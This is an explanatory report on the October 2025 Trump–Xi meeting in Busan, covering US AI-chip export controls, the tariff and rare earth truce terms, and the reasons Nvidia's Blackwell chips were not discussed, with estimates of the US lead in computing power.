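# The October 2025 Trump–Xi meeting in Busan and the Nvidia Blackwell chips left out of it

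## Chip controls and the trade conflict before the meeting, 2022 to October 2025

On 30 October 2025 US president Donald Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met for about 100 minutes at Gimhae air base in Busan, South Korea, their first meeting in person since 2019. They agreed to a one-year truce in a trade war in which new US tariffs on Chinese goods had at one point reached 145%. Before the meeting Trump had said he might discuss Blackwell chips, the newest artificial intelligence (AI) processors then on sale from the American company Nvidia, which US rules kept out of China. Afterwards he said Blackwell had not come up.

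Two disputes lay behind the meeting. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, arguing that China's military would use them. Since early 2025 the two countries had also been raising tariffs on each other, while China limited its exports of rare earths. These metals are used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and China dominates their processing. Officials in Washington had long treated the chip rules as a security matter that did not belong in trade talks. That separation had largely broken down by October 2025, mostly over about three months that summer.

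### What the chip rules forbade

Training an AI model on data takes enormous numbers of chips working together for long periods, and running the finished model, called inference, takes more. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025), the computing power used for a leading training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who supports the controls, thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent and electricity, which leaves hardware as the one clear American advantage. If so, hardware is also the only one of these areas where an export ban could have much effect.

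On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, imposed the first broad restrictions. It began to require a government licence for sending China high-end AI chips and many of the machines that make them. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives weapons of mass destruction, military planning, autonomous military systems and human rights abuses as the reasons, and does not include trade among them.

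The first rule restricted only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of connections to other chips, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Nvidia could therefore keep the processing power and slow the connections. It reduced the connection speed of its A100 and H100 chips from 600 gigabytes a second to 400 and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

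In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and adopted a score called total processing performance (TPP). The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) is:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

The 2 is there because manufacturers' datasheets count each multiply-and-add as two operations. The score is therefore the datasheet speed multiplied by the number of bits. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence, and BIS presumes it will refuse licences for China.

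The H200, a full-strength chip from Nvidia's Hopper generation, the one before Blackwell, illustrates the calculation. Nvidia (2023) gave its 8-bit speed as 3,958 trillion operations a second, "with sparsity". Sparsity is a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. It doubles the rated speed, and BIS does not count it. The speed without sparsity is therefore 1,979, and multiplying by 8 bits gives a score of 15,832. The table also gives scores for a Blackwell chip and for the H20, a weakened Hopper chip that Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule. The speeds for those two come from *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

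| Chip | 8-bit speed without sparsity (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 0.5 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 5,000 | 40,000 | 8.3 |

There are lower lines too. BIS also divides a chip's TPP by its area of silicon in square millimetres, to stop companies from packing strong processors into small chips that each slip under the limit. If this "performance density" is 5.92 or more, the strictest controls begin at a TPP of 1,600. A middle tier, which covers less dense chips, begins at 2,400. The H20 misses that tier by 32 points, and nobody supposes that this was luck. (The 1,600 line also accounts for a figure common in the debate, that the H200 is almost ten times over the limit. Against 4,800 it is a little over three times.)

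Nvidia's main Blackwell chips for data centres went on sale after the 2023 rule and were far above its threshold, so the rule barred their export to China without a separate ban. They stayed barred throughout 2025, regardless of what happened to the H20.

### Tariffs, rare earths and the May truce

Trump began the 2025 tariffs in February with an extra 10% on Chinese goods over the trade in ingredients for fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. He doubled it to 20% in March. On 2 April he also announced a "reciprocal" tariff, which was 34% for China. China matched it, and Trump responded by raising his. By 11 April the reciprocal tariff was 125%, which brought the two US tariffs to a combined 145%. China's tariff on American goods reached 125%.

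China also had stronger leverage than tariffs. On 4 April it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them, and carmakers in several countries soon ran short. Tariffs make goods more expensive, but a factory that cannot get magnets has to stop production. This difference largely explains what the United States was later willing to give up.

Negotiators met in Geneva and announced a truce on 12 May. Each side cut its April tariff to 10%. The United States suspended the other 24 percentage points of its original 34% tariff for 90 days and kept the fentanyl tariff at 20%. In August the two governments extended the arrangement to 10 November 2025. This was one of the deadlines the leaders faced when they met in Busan eleven days earlier.

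### Export controls enter the bargaining

The truce ran into trouble within weeks because American officials thought China was slow to license rare earths. At the end of May, BIS told makers of chip-design software, a field in which American firms are strong, that they would need licences to sell in China. It withdrew the requirement in early July. According to the Congressional Research Service, this came after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms.

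This is the clearest exchange of the year. Dropping the software curbs was defensible because they were about five weeks old and had been imposed during a trade dispute, so their removal only restored the rules that had applied in the spring. But they were export controls from the same bureau that wrote the chip rules, and China had now seen that restricting magnet supplies could get such a control removed.

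The H20 is a harder case because the government had given a security reason for restricting it. On 9 April, officials told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence for China. According to Nvidia's filing to investors, the government was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The H20 had a low TPP, but TPP measures calculation, and inference often depends more on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory. Nvidia had kept the H20's memory fast. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, which urged BIS to block the chip, estimated that it ran models about 20% faster than the banned H100. The think tank later estimated that Nvidia had made about 1.46 million H20s by the end of 2025.

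In July the administration reversed itself and assured Nvidia that it could resume sales. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) attributes the reversal to intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had recently visited both the White House and Beijing. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Reuters that the H20 had been included in the trade deal along with the magnets. Both explanations may be true, and it is hard to say how much weight each deserves. Lutnick's matters more for what came later, because he was in charge of export controls and described one as part of a trade bargain.

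In August, BIS approved licences for the H20, and for a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed to two legal obstacles: the Constitution forbids the federal government to tax exports, and a statute forbids BIS to charge fees for export licences. The revenue share also does not reduce any danger the chips pose in Chinese hands, and if they pose none, the April restriction is hard to explain.

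The Financial Times reported on 28 July that the administration had also frozen new export controls on China to protect the talks. By the end of the summer, the administration had dropped one control after a concession on magnets, relaxed another for money and perhaps for magnets too, and reportedly held back new ones. The Congressional Research Service noted former US officials' objection that earlier administrations had refused when China tried to negotiate on such terms.

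China rejected the chips it had just been allowed to buy. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over supposed security flaws in the H20, and officials pressed Chinese companies not to order it. In September they effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another less powerful chip made for China. That month the market regulator also announced that Nvidia had broken the terms of a 2020 antitrust decision. By December the Institute for Progress was describing both chips as banned from import.

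McGuire thinks the refusal was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get a better offer. He argues that China makes so few AI chips that any American chip would help, so the only other explanation is that Beijing did not grasp how severe its shortage was. That seems too hasty, because Beijing may have understood the shortage and accepted it for a while to guarantee customers for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. The Institute for Progress leans towards that explanation, though it doubts that the official reasons were the whole story. Either way, the H20 had lost most of its value as something Washington could offer, and attention turned to more powerful chips.

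### From the Affiliates Rule to Kuala Lumpur

In mid-September negotiators met in Madrid and reached an understanding that seemed to steady things. It lasted about two weeks.

On 29 September BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, also called the 50% rule. Until then, BIS's main blacklist, the Entity List, had applied only to the companies it named, so a restricted firm could often keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary. The new rule automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by one or more restricted companies. This made sense as an enforcement measure, since it addressed a gap that critics had complained about for years. But it also immediately brought a very large number of Chinese firms under US restrictions during a truce. China's commerce ministry treated it as a breach of what the two sides had just agreed.

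China responded on 9 October with controls that went much further than its April licensing rules. It added five more rare earths to the controlled list and restricted the technology for mining and processing them. It also extended its controls to goods made abroad. From 1 December, a company outside China would need a Chinese licence to export certain products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Licence applications connected with the most advanced chips, or with AI of potential military use, would get case-by-case review. The United States had for years used the same technique against China, controlling foreign-made chips that were made with American technology. China is very unlikely to have drafted such elaborate rules in the ten days after the Affiliates Rule, so that rule may explain their timing better than their content.

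Trump responded the next day by threatening a 100% tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November, on top of existing tariffs, and export controls on "any and all critical software". By announcing the two together, he openly used export controls as a weapon in the trade fight. The German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit* (2025) describes China's approach in these weeks as "escalating to de-escalate", meaning that Beijing showed how much damage it could do in order to force a return to the Madrid understanding.

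Both governments seem to have wanted to avoid an escalation on 1 November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led two days of talks in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, and on 26 October Bessent announced "a very successful framework" for the two presidents to settle in person. The Chinese side called it a preliminary consensus. Bessent said he no longer expected the 100% tariff to take effect, and that he expected China to delay its new rare earth rules. After the talks, China's state news agency listed export controls among the subjects, straight after farm goods.

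## What the two leaders agreed in Busan

Trump and Xi met late in the morning in a VIP building at Gimhae, while South Korea was hosting an Asia-Pacific summit. They had last met at the G20 summit in Osaka in 2019. Trump brought Bessent, Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Xi brought senior diplomat Wang Yi, top Communist Party official Cai Qi and He Lifeng, who had negotiated in Kuala Lumpur. Trump had expected the meeting to last three or four hours, according to DW's *Trump-Xi talks buy time not trust over trade dispute* (2025). It lasted 100 minutes, and the two leaders held no joint news conference.

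Xi warned against "a vicious cycle of mutual retaliation", according to *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He also named artificial intelligence, telecom fraud and infectious diseases among the subjects on which the two countries could work together. Trump told reporters afterwards that they had talked about Ukraine for a long time, that Taiwan "never came up", and that he would visit China in April.

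The meeting could be short because negotiators had settled most of the terms in Kuala Lumpur four days earlier. Trump called the deal the "Kuala Lumpur Joint Arrangement" in his order on the reciprocal tariff. The two governments did not publish a joint text, so the terms come from a statement that China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, issued on the day of the meeting and from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), which followed on 1 November.

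| Subject | White House | MOFCOM |
|---|---|---|
| Fentanyl tariff | US takes off 10 points from 10 November 2025 | US removes "the 10-percent" tariff; no date |
| Reciprocal tariff | 10% stays; US suspends the rest until 10 November 2026 | US suspends 24 points for another year |
| China's retaliatory tariffs | China suspends all those announced since 4 March 2025 | China makes "corresponding adjustments" |
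| Affiliates Rule | US suspends it for a year from 10 November 2025 | US suspends it for a year |
| Rare earth controls of 9 October | China suspends them worldwide; no end date | China suspends them for a year and will "study and refine specific plans" |
| Older mineral controls | China issues general licences that in effect remove them | No mention |
| Port fees | US suspends its measures for a year from 10 November 2025; China removes its own | Both suspend for a year, the US first |
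| Soybeans | China buys 12 million tonnes in the last two months of 2025, then 25 million a year in 2026, 2027 and 2028 | "Expanding agricultural product trade"; no figures |
| Fentanyl ingredients | China stops shipping certain chemicals to North America and strictly controls others worldwide | "Anti-drug cooperation"; no details |
| US chip companies | China ends its investigations of them | "Individual cases involving relevant enterprises" |
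| Nexperia | China ensures that shipments resume | No mention |
| TikTok | No mention | China will "properly resolve" the issues with the US |
| Investment | No mention | US made "positive commitments" |

The two governments' accounts match, apart from some wording, on the American tariffs, the Affiliates Rule, the October rare earth controls and the port fees. Most of the other gains the United States claimed rest on the White House's account. That account may still be accurate, since MOFCOM alluded to farm trade, fentanyl and company cases in a single sentence, and governments often prefer not to publicise their concessions. But it is harder to hold China to a figure it has never published. When a journalist asked for the soybean provisions on 27 November, MOFCOM (2025) gave no number and referred back to its October statement.

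China's soybean promise comes to 87 million tonnes by the end of 2028, two years after most of the American concessions were due to expire. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because China imported more than 105 million tonnes of soybeans from all countries in 2024, according to Kurtenbach's *Trump boasts after 'amazing' meeting with Xi* (2025), so 25 million a year would be less than a quarter of its needs. Before the trade war, China was already taking about half of American soybean exports. It also fell 60% short of its promise in a 2020 deal to buy at least $200 billion of extra American goods over two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Tariff Actions Since 2018* (2026).

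Trump also announced that China would start buying oil and gas from Alaska. Neither government included this in its list of terms, and Trump wrote in his post that officials would meet to see whether they could work out such a deal.

### The tariff cut

Trump told reporters that the fentanyl tariff would fall "effective immediately", but his order in the Federal Register, *Modifying Duties Addressing the Synthetic Opioid Supply Chain* (2025), cut it from 20% to 10% starting on 10 November. Half of the tariff remained, though the Chinese statement, read alone, might suggest that all of it had gone. The order has no end date, but Trump kept the right to change it if China did not act on fentanyl ingredients. The day after the meeting, he told reporters that he would "get rid of the other 10%" once he saw China acting.

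The agreement kept the reciprocal tariff unchanged. Without a new order, the 24 suspended percentage points would have come back on 10 November 2025, but Trump extended the suspension by a year in *Modifying Reciprocal Tariff Rates Consistent With the Economic and Trade Arrangement* (2025), also in the Federal Register. The 100% tariff he had threatened in October does not appear in either government's text, but Lowenkron (2025) reported in *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, probes on U.S. chip firms* that Washington was halting it.

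Medical face masks show what this meant for an importer. Two older tariffs, of 7.5% and 25%, apply to Chinese masks, according to Wong's Tax Policy Center paper *Modeling Tariff Complexity*. Both come under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States penalise unfair trade practices. The 2025 tariffs are added to these. The last column below gives the tariff an importer would have paid on the same masks if the truce had failed and Trump had carried out his threat.

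| Extra tariff on Chinese face masks | Before 10 November 2025 | From 10 November 2025 | With no truce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 301 (7.5% + 25%) | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Fentanyl | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Reciprocal | 10% | 10% | 34% |
| Threatened in October | – | – | 100% |
| Total | 62.5% | 52.5% | 186.5% |
| Tariff on $1,000 of masks | $625 | $525 | $1,865 |

These sums assume that the masks get no exemption, though Wong thinks they might. The truce was also narrow. It did not change an older schedule that would raise the Section 301 tariff on masks from 25% to 50% on 1 January 2026, bringing the total to 77.5%. An importer who saved $100 in November would therefore pay $250 more in January.

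"It was 57, now it's 47", Trump told reporters on the flight home, according to the Senate Democrats' *Transcript* (2025). He was referring to the average percentage tariff on Chinese goods, which fell by ten points because the fentanyl tariff was cut by that amount. He did not explain how he had arrived at 57. The Congressional Research Service gives lower averages, 49% before the cut and 39% after. Tariffs on Chinese goods averaged about 19% by 2019, and adding 20 points for the fentanyl tariff and 10 for the reciprocal tariff gives 49%. The agency left out tariffs on particular sectors, such as steel, and did not weight its averages by trade. Greer mentioned the sectoral tariffs when reporters asked about the rate, so they probably account for much of the eight-point gap between Trump's figures and the agency's.

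What China agreed to do about its tariffs is less clear. The White House said that China would suspend "all" the retaliatory tariffs it had announced since 4 March, including those on American chicken, wheat, corn and soybeans. Yet the Congressional Research Service puts China's average tariff on American goods at 31% both before and after the truce. That equals the 21% of March 2025 plus the 10% that China had kept from its April retaliation, so China seems to have kept the 10% after the truce too, as the United States did. MOFCOM's phrase "corresponding adjustments" fits these figures better than the White House's "all".

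Even the American documents give different dates. The White House said that Chinese exemptions for certain American imports would last until 31 December 2026. Trump's order gives 10 November 2026 as the end of those exemptions and 31 December as the end of China's suspension of its farm tariffs. Somebody seems to have swapped the two dates.

### Export controls and minerals

The truce centred on an exchange of concessions on export controls, with the United States yielding on its Affiliates Rule and China on its 9 October controls. On the plane, Trump and Greer talked at some length about rare earths but did not mention what the United States had given in return. Bloomberg's *Trump and Xi Ease Tension With Truce on Tariffs, Rare Earths* (2025), published that day, reports the American concession as something "Beijing said".

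China acted first, suspending six export control announcements on 7 November until 10 November 2026, according to CGTN's *Chinese commerce ministry suspends some export control measures announced on October 9* (2025). China later extended the pause to January 2027. The announcements covered rare earths, lithium batteries, synthetic graphite for battery anodes and superhard materials. The pause also included the rule on foreign goods containing traces of Chinese rare earths, which would have given Beijing some control over parts of the chip supply chain in countries outside the dispute.

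The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the Affiliates Rule from 10 November 2025. The suspension lasts through 9 November 2026 unless the bureau extends it. Neither side repealed anything. MOFCOM said the two governments would keep discussing what to do after the year ends, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025). MOFCOM's promise to "study and refine" the October controls sounds more like a plan to redraft them than to abandon them. The White House, by contrast, spoke of effectively eliminating China's "current and proposed" controls.

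The word "current" matters because China had already restricted gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite before 2025, and had required licences for seven rare earths since April 2025. These were the controls that had caused shortages, and the Chinese statement does not address them. The White House said that China would issue general licences for all these materials to benefit American users and their suppliers, and that this meant the "de facto removal" of the controls.

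It has described those controls in two ways. Lowenkron and EY's *US President announces new trade and economic deal with China* (2025) both reported the original wording, that the licences removed controls imposed "in April 2025 and October 2022". The text now refers to controls imposed "since 2023", though it is still dated 1 November. The United States introduced its own chip rules in October 2022, so the original wording was probably a mistake. Still, the change gives some reason to doubt that the two sides had agreed on a list.

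China's own announcement was narrower. On 9 November MOFCOM suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, along with stricter checks on graphite, until 27 November 2026. It kept its ban on exports to American military users. The law firm Pillsbury noted that China had announced no change to the April 2025 licensing of rare earths. A general licence would leave that system in place. It lets an approved exporter ship repeatedly without asking each time, and the government can revoke it.

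The two governments also described the agreement on port fees differently. The United States had introduced charges on Chinese-built ships after investigating China's shipbuilding industry, and China had responded with its own fees. The White House said that China would "remove" its measures and lift sanctions on shipping companies. MOFCOM said only that it would suspend its countermeasures for a year once the American suspension took effect.

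### What the truce contained on semiconductors

Three of the terms concerned chips, but none allowed the sale of more powerful AI chips to China. The total processing performance (TPP) thresholds and the licence requirement for chips above them did not change.

The only American concession on technology was to suspend the Affiliates Rule. The suspension let blacklisted Chinese chip companies keep buying through unlisted subsidiaries for another year. This was a real concession, but it only returned export controls to where they stood on 28 September.

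China's first concession on chips was to end its investigations of American companies in the semiconductor supply chain, including antitrust and anti-dumping cases. The White House did not name the companies. Its description is broad enough to cover the antitrust case against Nvidia, but the phrase about "individual cases" from China's commerce ministry commits China to very little.

The agreement also covered Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes basic chips, partly in China. These cheap parts control power in cars and appliances and are not used to train AI models. Nexperia's Chinese plants had stopped shipping them, and carmakers feared that they would have to halt production. The White House said that China would take "appropriate measures" to resume shipments.

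The German Marshall Fund also counted the suspension of an American investigation of Chinese semiconductors among Beijing's gains, but neither government listed it. The suspended investigation they listed covered shipping, logistics and shipbuilding.

### Who gained more

Trump rated the meeting 12 out of 10, and the White House called the deal "a massive victory". American farm groups had reason to be pleased because China had been boycotting American soybeans. In *U.S.-China Trade and Economic Deal Draws Praise* (2025), the US trade representative's office quoted Zippy Duvall, president of the American Farm Bureau Federation, as saying the group was "encouraged" by the purchases. Rare earths are a better argument for the American side. China had been about to claim a veto over goods made all over the world, and the United States got it to hold off for a year in return for setting aside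 a rule that was only a month old.

Others thought China had gained more. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, told DW that rare earths had given China "the upper hand". She pointed out that the United States had cut its tariff without any detail on how China would ease its export licences. The German Marshall Fund judged that the deal returned both countries to their positions before September, and that Beijing would conclude its escalation had worked.

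China left Busan worse off than it had been in January 2025, because its exports still faced 20 points of new tariffs, but better off than in September. The Affiliates Rule and the October controls roughly cancel out, as do the two sets of port fees. That leaves a ten-point American tariff cut in exchange for soybean purchases that partly restored a trade China had cut off, an end to investigations China had opened, and a promise on fentanyl that Washington would have to check. By this measure, China got a somewhat better deal than the United States, unless the general licences turned out to be as broad as the White House said.

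Investors were unsure how to interpret the meeting. Chinese shares rose beforehand and then slipped back, and Anna Wu, a strategist at the investment firm Van Eck, said investors saw a "tactical truce". Deborah Elms, head of trade policy at the Hinrich Foundation, noted that the leaders had no prepared announcement. She thought neither side had been clear about what it might announce, and both worried that the other's commitments could still change.

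## Why Blackwell chips were not discussed

On 11 August 2025, while defending the H20 deal at a press conference, Trump said he would not make a deal to sell China the Blackwell chip as it stood, but might for a weaker version. He proposed to "take 30 percent to 50 percent off of it", according to CNN's *Trump Deploys National Guard to D.C* (2025). He compared this to selling other countries fighter jets that are 20% less capable than America's own, and said he thought Huang was coming to see him about Blackwell again.

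On 19 August BNN Bloomberg (2025), citing two unnamed people, reported that Nvidia was developing such a chip, tentatively called the B30A. Three days later Huang confirmed that Nvidia was discussing a new chip for China with the administration, saying, ‘It’s up to, of course, the United States government’ (Kurtenbach, 2025).

Trump raised expectations again on 29 October, on a flight from Japan to South Korea. A reporter asked whether he would agree with Xi to license Blackwell chips or downgraded ones. Trump called Blackwell "super-duper" and said it was probably ten years ahead of any other chip, though in August he had said five. He added, "I think we may be talking about that with President Xi", according to *Air Force One Press Gaggle 10/28/25* (Rev, 2025). *Remarks and an Exchange With Reporters Aboard Air Force One* (Office of the Federal Register, 2025) gives the time as 10:38 a.m.,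 about a day before he met Xi. The remarks helped make Nvidia the first company worth $5 trillion, according to *Nvidia chief still hopes to sell Blackwell chips to China* (Hawkins and Xiao, 2025).

After the meeting, Trump said that chips had come up and that China was "gonna be talking to NVIDIA and others about taking chips". In the transcript from Senate Democrats, he recalled telling Xi, "That's really between you and NVIDIA", and described the United States as "the arbitrator or the referee", although Nvidia needed a licence from the US government. When a reporter asked whether he meant downgraded Blackwell chips, Trump said, "Not the Blackwell. We're not talking about the Blackwell, that just came out yesterday." Blackwell had come out earlier than that, and Trump had been discussing it in public since August. Greer then told reporters that Blackwell chips "of course, weren't discussed"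 and that the American side had focused on rare earths.

Over the following week the administration's position hardened, though it left room for some sales. In a CBS interview recorded the day after the meeting and broadcast on 2 November, Trump said he would let China deal with Nvidia, but not for the most advanced chips, which would give China "an equal advantage" in AI, according to Rev's *The Donald Trump 2025 60 Minutes Interview* (2025). He also said nobody outside the United States would get them. He can hardly have meant this literally, because Nvidia had just announced that South Korea's government and companies would deploy more than 260,000 of its processors, as TechInformed noted alongside the interview. On 4 November his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the administration did not want to sell Blackwell chips to China "at this time". Clifford (2025), in *Nvidia’s Blackwell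 Not For Sale to China ‘At This Time’*, added that Bessent had suggested China might get them once they were outdated.

Most of these statements were about Nvidia's best chips, but Nvidia hoped to sell a weaker one. The clearest answer on the weaker chip came around 7 November, when the news site The Information reported that the White House had told other federal agencies it would not permit sales of it. *Nvidia says no active talks on selling Blackwell chip to China* (De Sa-Mota, 2025) summarised the report, which cited three unnamed people and said that Nvidia had already supplied samples.

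### What changed between 29 and 30 October

The most detailed explanation appeared in *Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia’s push to export AI chips to China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025), published in the Wall Street Journal on 3 November. It reported that Trump had wanted to discuss Huang's request to allow Blackwell sales, but his advisers opposed it as they prepared for the meeting. Rubio and other top officials told him the sales would strengthen China's AI data centres and threaten national security, and Greer and Lutnick also opposed them. The United States was already preparing other concessions to get rare earth magnets, and Trump, facing "nearly unified opposition", dropped the subject.

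This account of private conversations comes from unnamed current and former officials, and officials who win an argument have an obvious motive for describing it to reporters. But it fits the public record. Rubio, Greer and Lutnick were all in Busan, and Trump went from expecting to discuss Blackwell to dismissing the idea in about a day. Lutnick's reported opposition to selling Blackwell is also consistent with his position in July, when he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack", according to Fortune (2025). He was defending sales of the H20, which he called Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip, rather than sales of its best.

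Trump may also have wanted to avoid trouble in Congress. Reuters' *Nvidia's Blackwell Chip Not Discussed at Busan Summit* (2025) called Blackwell exports a "potentially thorny subject" that he had decided not to broach. Hours after the meeting, House members introduced a bipartisan bill to make chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, and Hawkins and Xiao reported that worry about Blackwell sales was one of the main reasons for it. This explanation is weak because the Senate had already passed an earlier version of the bill when Trump talked up Blackwell on the plane, and Hawkins and Xiao do not connect the bill to his decision. At most, Congress probably gave his advisers another argument for avoiding the subject.

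Another possibility is that Xi did not ask, since Beijing was already steering Chinese firms away from Nvidia's weaker chips, as Bloomberg's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn’t Cover Blackwell* (2025) pointed out. Trump had said on 29 October that China "terminated the relationship with Nvidia". Huang said that week that Nvidia had not applied for licences to send China its newest chips, because the Chinese had "made it very clear that they don't want Nvidia to be there right now", according to Devdiscourse's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia’s Blackwell chip with Xi*. (This does not contradict the Journal's report that he had asked Trump to allow sales. A company can lobby for a change in policy before it files any paperwork.)

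The evidence about what Xi wanted is indirect, however, and some of it suggests that China did want Blackwell chips. Chinese technology companies had privately called the B30A's expected price a "good deal", and Beijing may have been refusing weaker chips to get better ones. Even if Xi showed no interest, that would not explain why Trump decided against raising a subject that, according to the Journal, he had wanted to raise. The advisers' objections explain his change of mind better. China's attitude helps explain why Trump lost little by dropping the subject, since he got the rare earth pause without offering Blackwell.

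### The chip Nvidia wanted to sell

Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chip, the B300, has two processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) and eight stacks of fast memory. The B30A would have one die and four stacks, giving it about half the performance. These details of the B30A, which Nvidia had not released, come from press reports. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), published five days before the Busan meeting, used them to estimate the chip's total processing performance (TPP). The last row of the table divides TPP by price.

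| | H20 | B30A | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | about 30,000 | about 60,000 |
| Reported price | $10,000–13,000 | $22,500 | $53,000 |
| TPP per $1,000 | 182–237 | 1,333 | 1,132 |

The B30A would therefore have more than 12 times the processing power of the H20 for about twice the price. Its score would be a little over six times the main licensing threshold and more than 18 times the lower threshold for dense chips. For each dollar spent on chips, a Chinese buyer of B30As would get slightly more processing power than an American buyer of B300s. The B30A would also have more than twice the processing power of Huawei's Ascend 910C, then China's best AI chip, and its memory would be 25% faster.

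Cutting a chip's performance in half does little to hold back a buyer who can afford two. The Institute for Progress estimated what it would cost a Chinese lab to match a cluster of B300s using B30As. About 71% of the cost of a B300 cluster is servers, 19% is networking and 10% is energy. The Chinese lab would need twice as many servers at about 55% of the price each, so it would pay 1.1 times as much for them. It would pay twice as much for networking and, because the think tank expects the weaker servers to use much less power, about 0.8 times as much for energy:

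(0.71 × 1.1) + (0.19 × 2) + (0.10 × 0.8) ≈ 1.24

The extra cost is about 24%, which the think tank rounds to 20% and thinks Chinese subsidies could easily cover. The energy figure is a guess based on older chips, but it has little effect on the result. If the B30A servers saved no energy for the same work, the extra cost would still be only 26%. The price matters more, and Nvidia had not announced one.

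Trump's comparison with fighter jets fails for the same reason. AI companies routinely train models on thousands of chips working together, whereas an air force cannot combine two weak jets into a good one.

### Estimates of the American lead

The Institute for Progress also estimated how many times more AI computing power the United States would gain in 2026 than China. It measured chips by the number of B300s they would equal. American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million, and Chinese companies 167,000. Buyers in the United States would get three-quarters of the American chips that did not go to China, and buyers in other countries the rest. If China got no American chips, the American lead would be:

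(0.75 × 6.89 million) ÷ 0.167 million ≈ 31

Any American chips China obtained would add to the 0.167 million. The result also depends on whether chipmakers could expand production to meet Chinese demand. If they could not, each chip sold to China would leave one fewer for other buyers.

| What reaches China in 2026 | B300 equivalents (millions) | US lead if production expands | US lead if it cannot |
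|---|---|---|---|
| No American chips | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| Smuggled chips only, 4% of planned US output | 0.28 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.13 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.95 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 45% of all US companies' planned output | 3.10 | 1.6 | China leads by 1.1 |

The 4% comes from an estimate of smuggling in 2024. Nvidia earned 26% of its revenue in China before the 2022 controls, and 45% assumes that Chinese firms would stockpile chips as they had stockpiled chipmaking machines. (For one version of the last row, the study's text gives 31% of planned output, but only 45% produces its result of 1.6. The 31% seems to be China's share of actual sales.)

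News coverage such as *Nvidia Blackwell Chip Sales to China Would End US AI Lead* focused on the fall in the US lead from about 30 to 4. The higher figure, 31, assumes that the United States stops all smuggling, which it had not done. The more realistic comparison is between about 12 and 4. That is still a large loss, and it does not depend much on the forecast for Chinese chipmakers. If they produced twice as much as expected, a lead of 31 would fall to about 15, but a lead of 4 would fall only to about 3.5.

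These figures count only the chips each country adds in one year. The Institute for Progress put the existing American advantage in AI supercomputers at about five to one. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, about three to one, with a wider gap in computing power because of differences between the chips. A year in which the United States added four times as much as China would therefore leave its overall lead about the same or slightly smaller. A ban would widen the lead, moderate sales would mainly keep it from widening, and only the larger sales in the table would quickly shrink it.

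The most important assumption is how many chips China would buy, which Washington could limit through licences, as it had with the H20. The Institute for Progress, which favours strict controls, did not include a scenario in which Washington allowed only a small number of B30As. Under its formula, sales equal to 5% of Nvidia's output, with no smuggling, would leave the lead at about 13.

### The arguments for and against selling

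Opponents of Blackwell sales to China thought the sales would end or weaken US export controls. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress said that selling any meaningful quantity would amount to "functionally ending the export control regime", according to *Nvidia Blackwell Chip Sales to China Would End US AI Lead*. Konstantin Pilz, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told Domino Theory that sales would be a "drastic and unprecedented weakening" of the controls. The Foundation for American Innovation's *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing* (2025) also opposed the sales.

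Some of this opposition is about military use. Rubio reportedly made a national security case to Trump, and the administration's AI Action Plan, published in July, said that advanced computing enables "novel military capabilities". The Institute for Progress expected Blackwell chips to spread through China's security agencies. But an army may need far fewer chips than a large AI company, and the think tank's smuggling estimate is equivalent to 276,000 B300s a year. If so, a ban would limit the size of China's AI industry more than it would keep chips from China's military.

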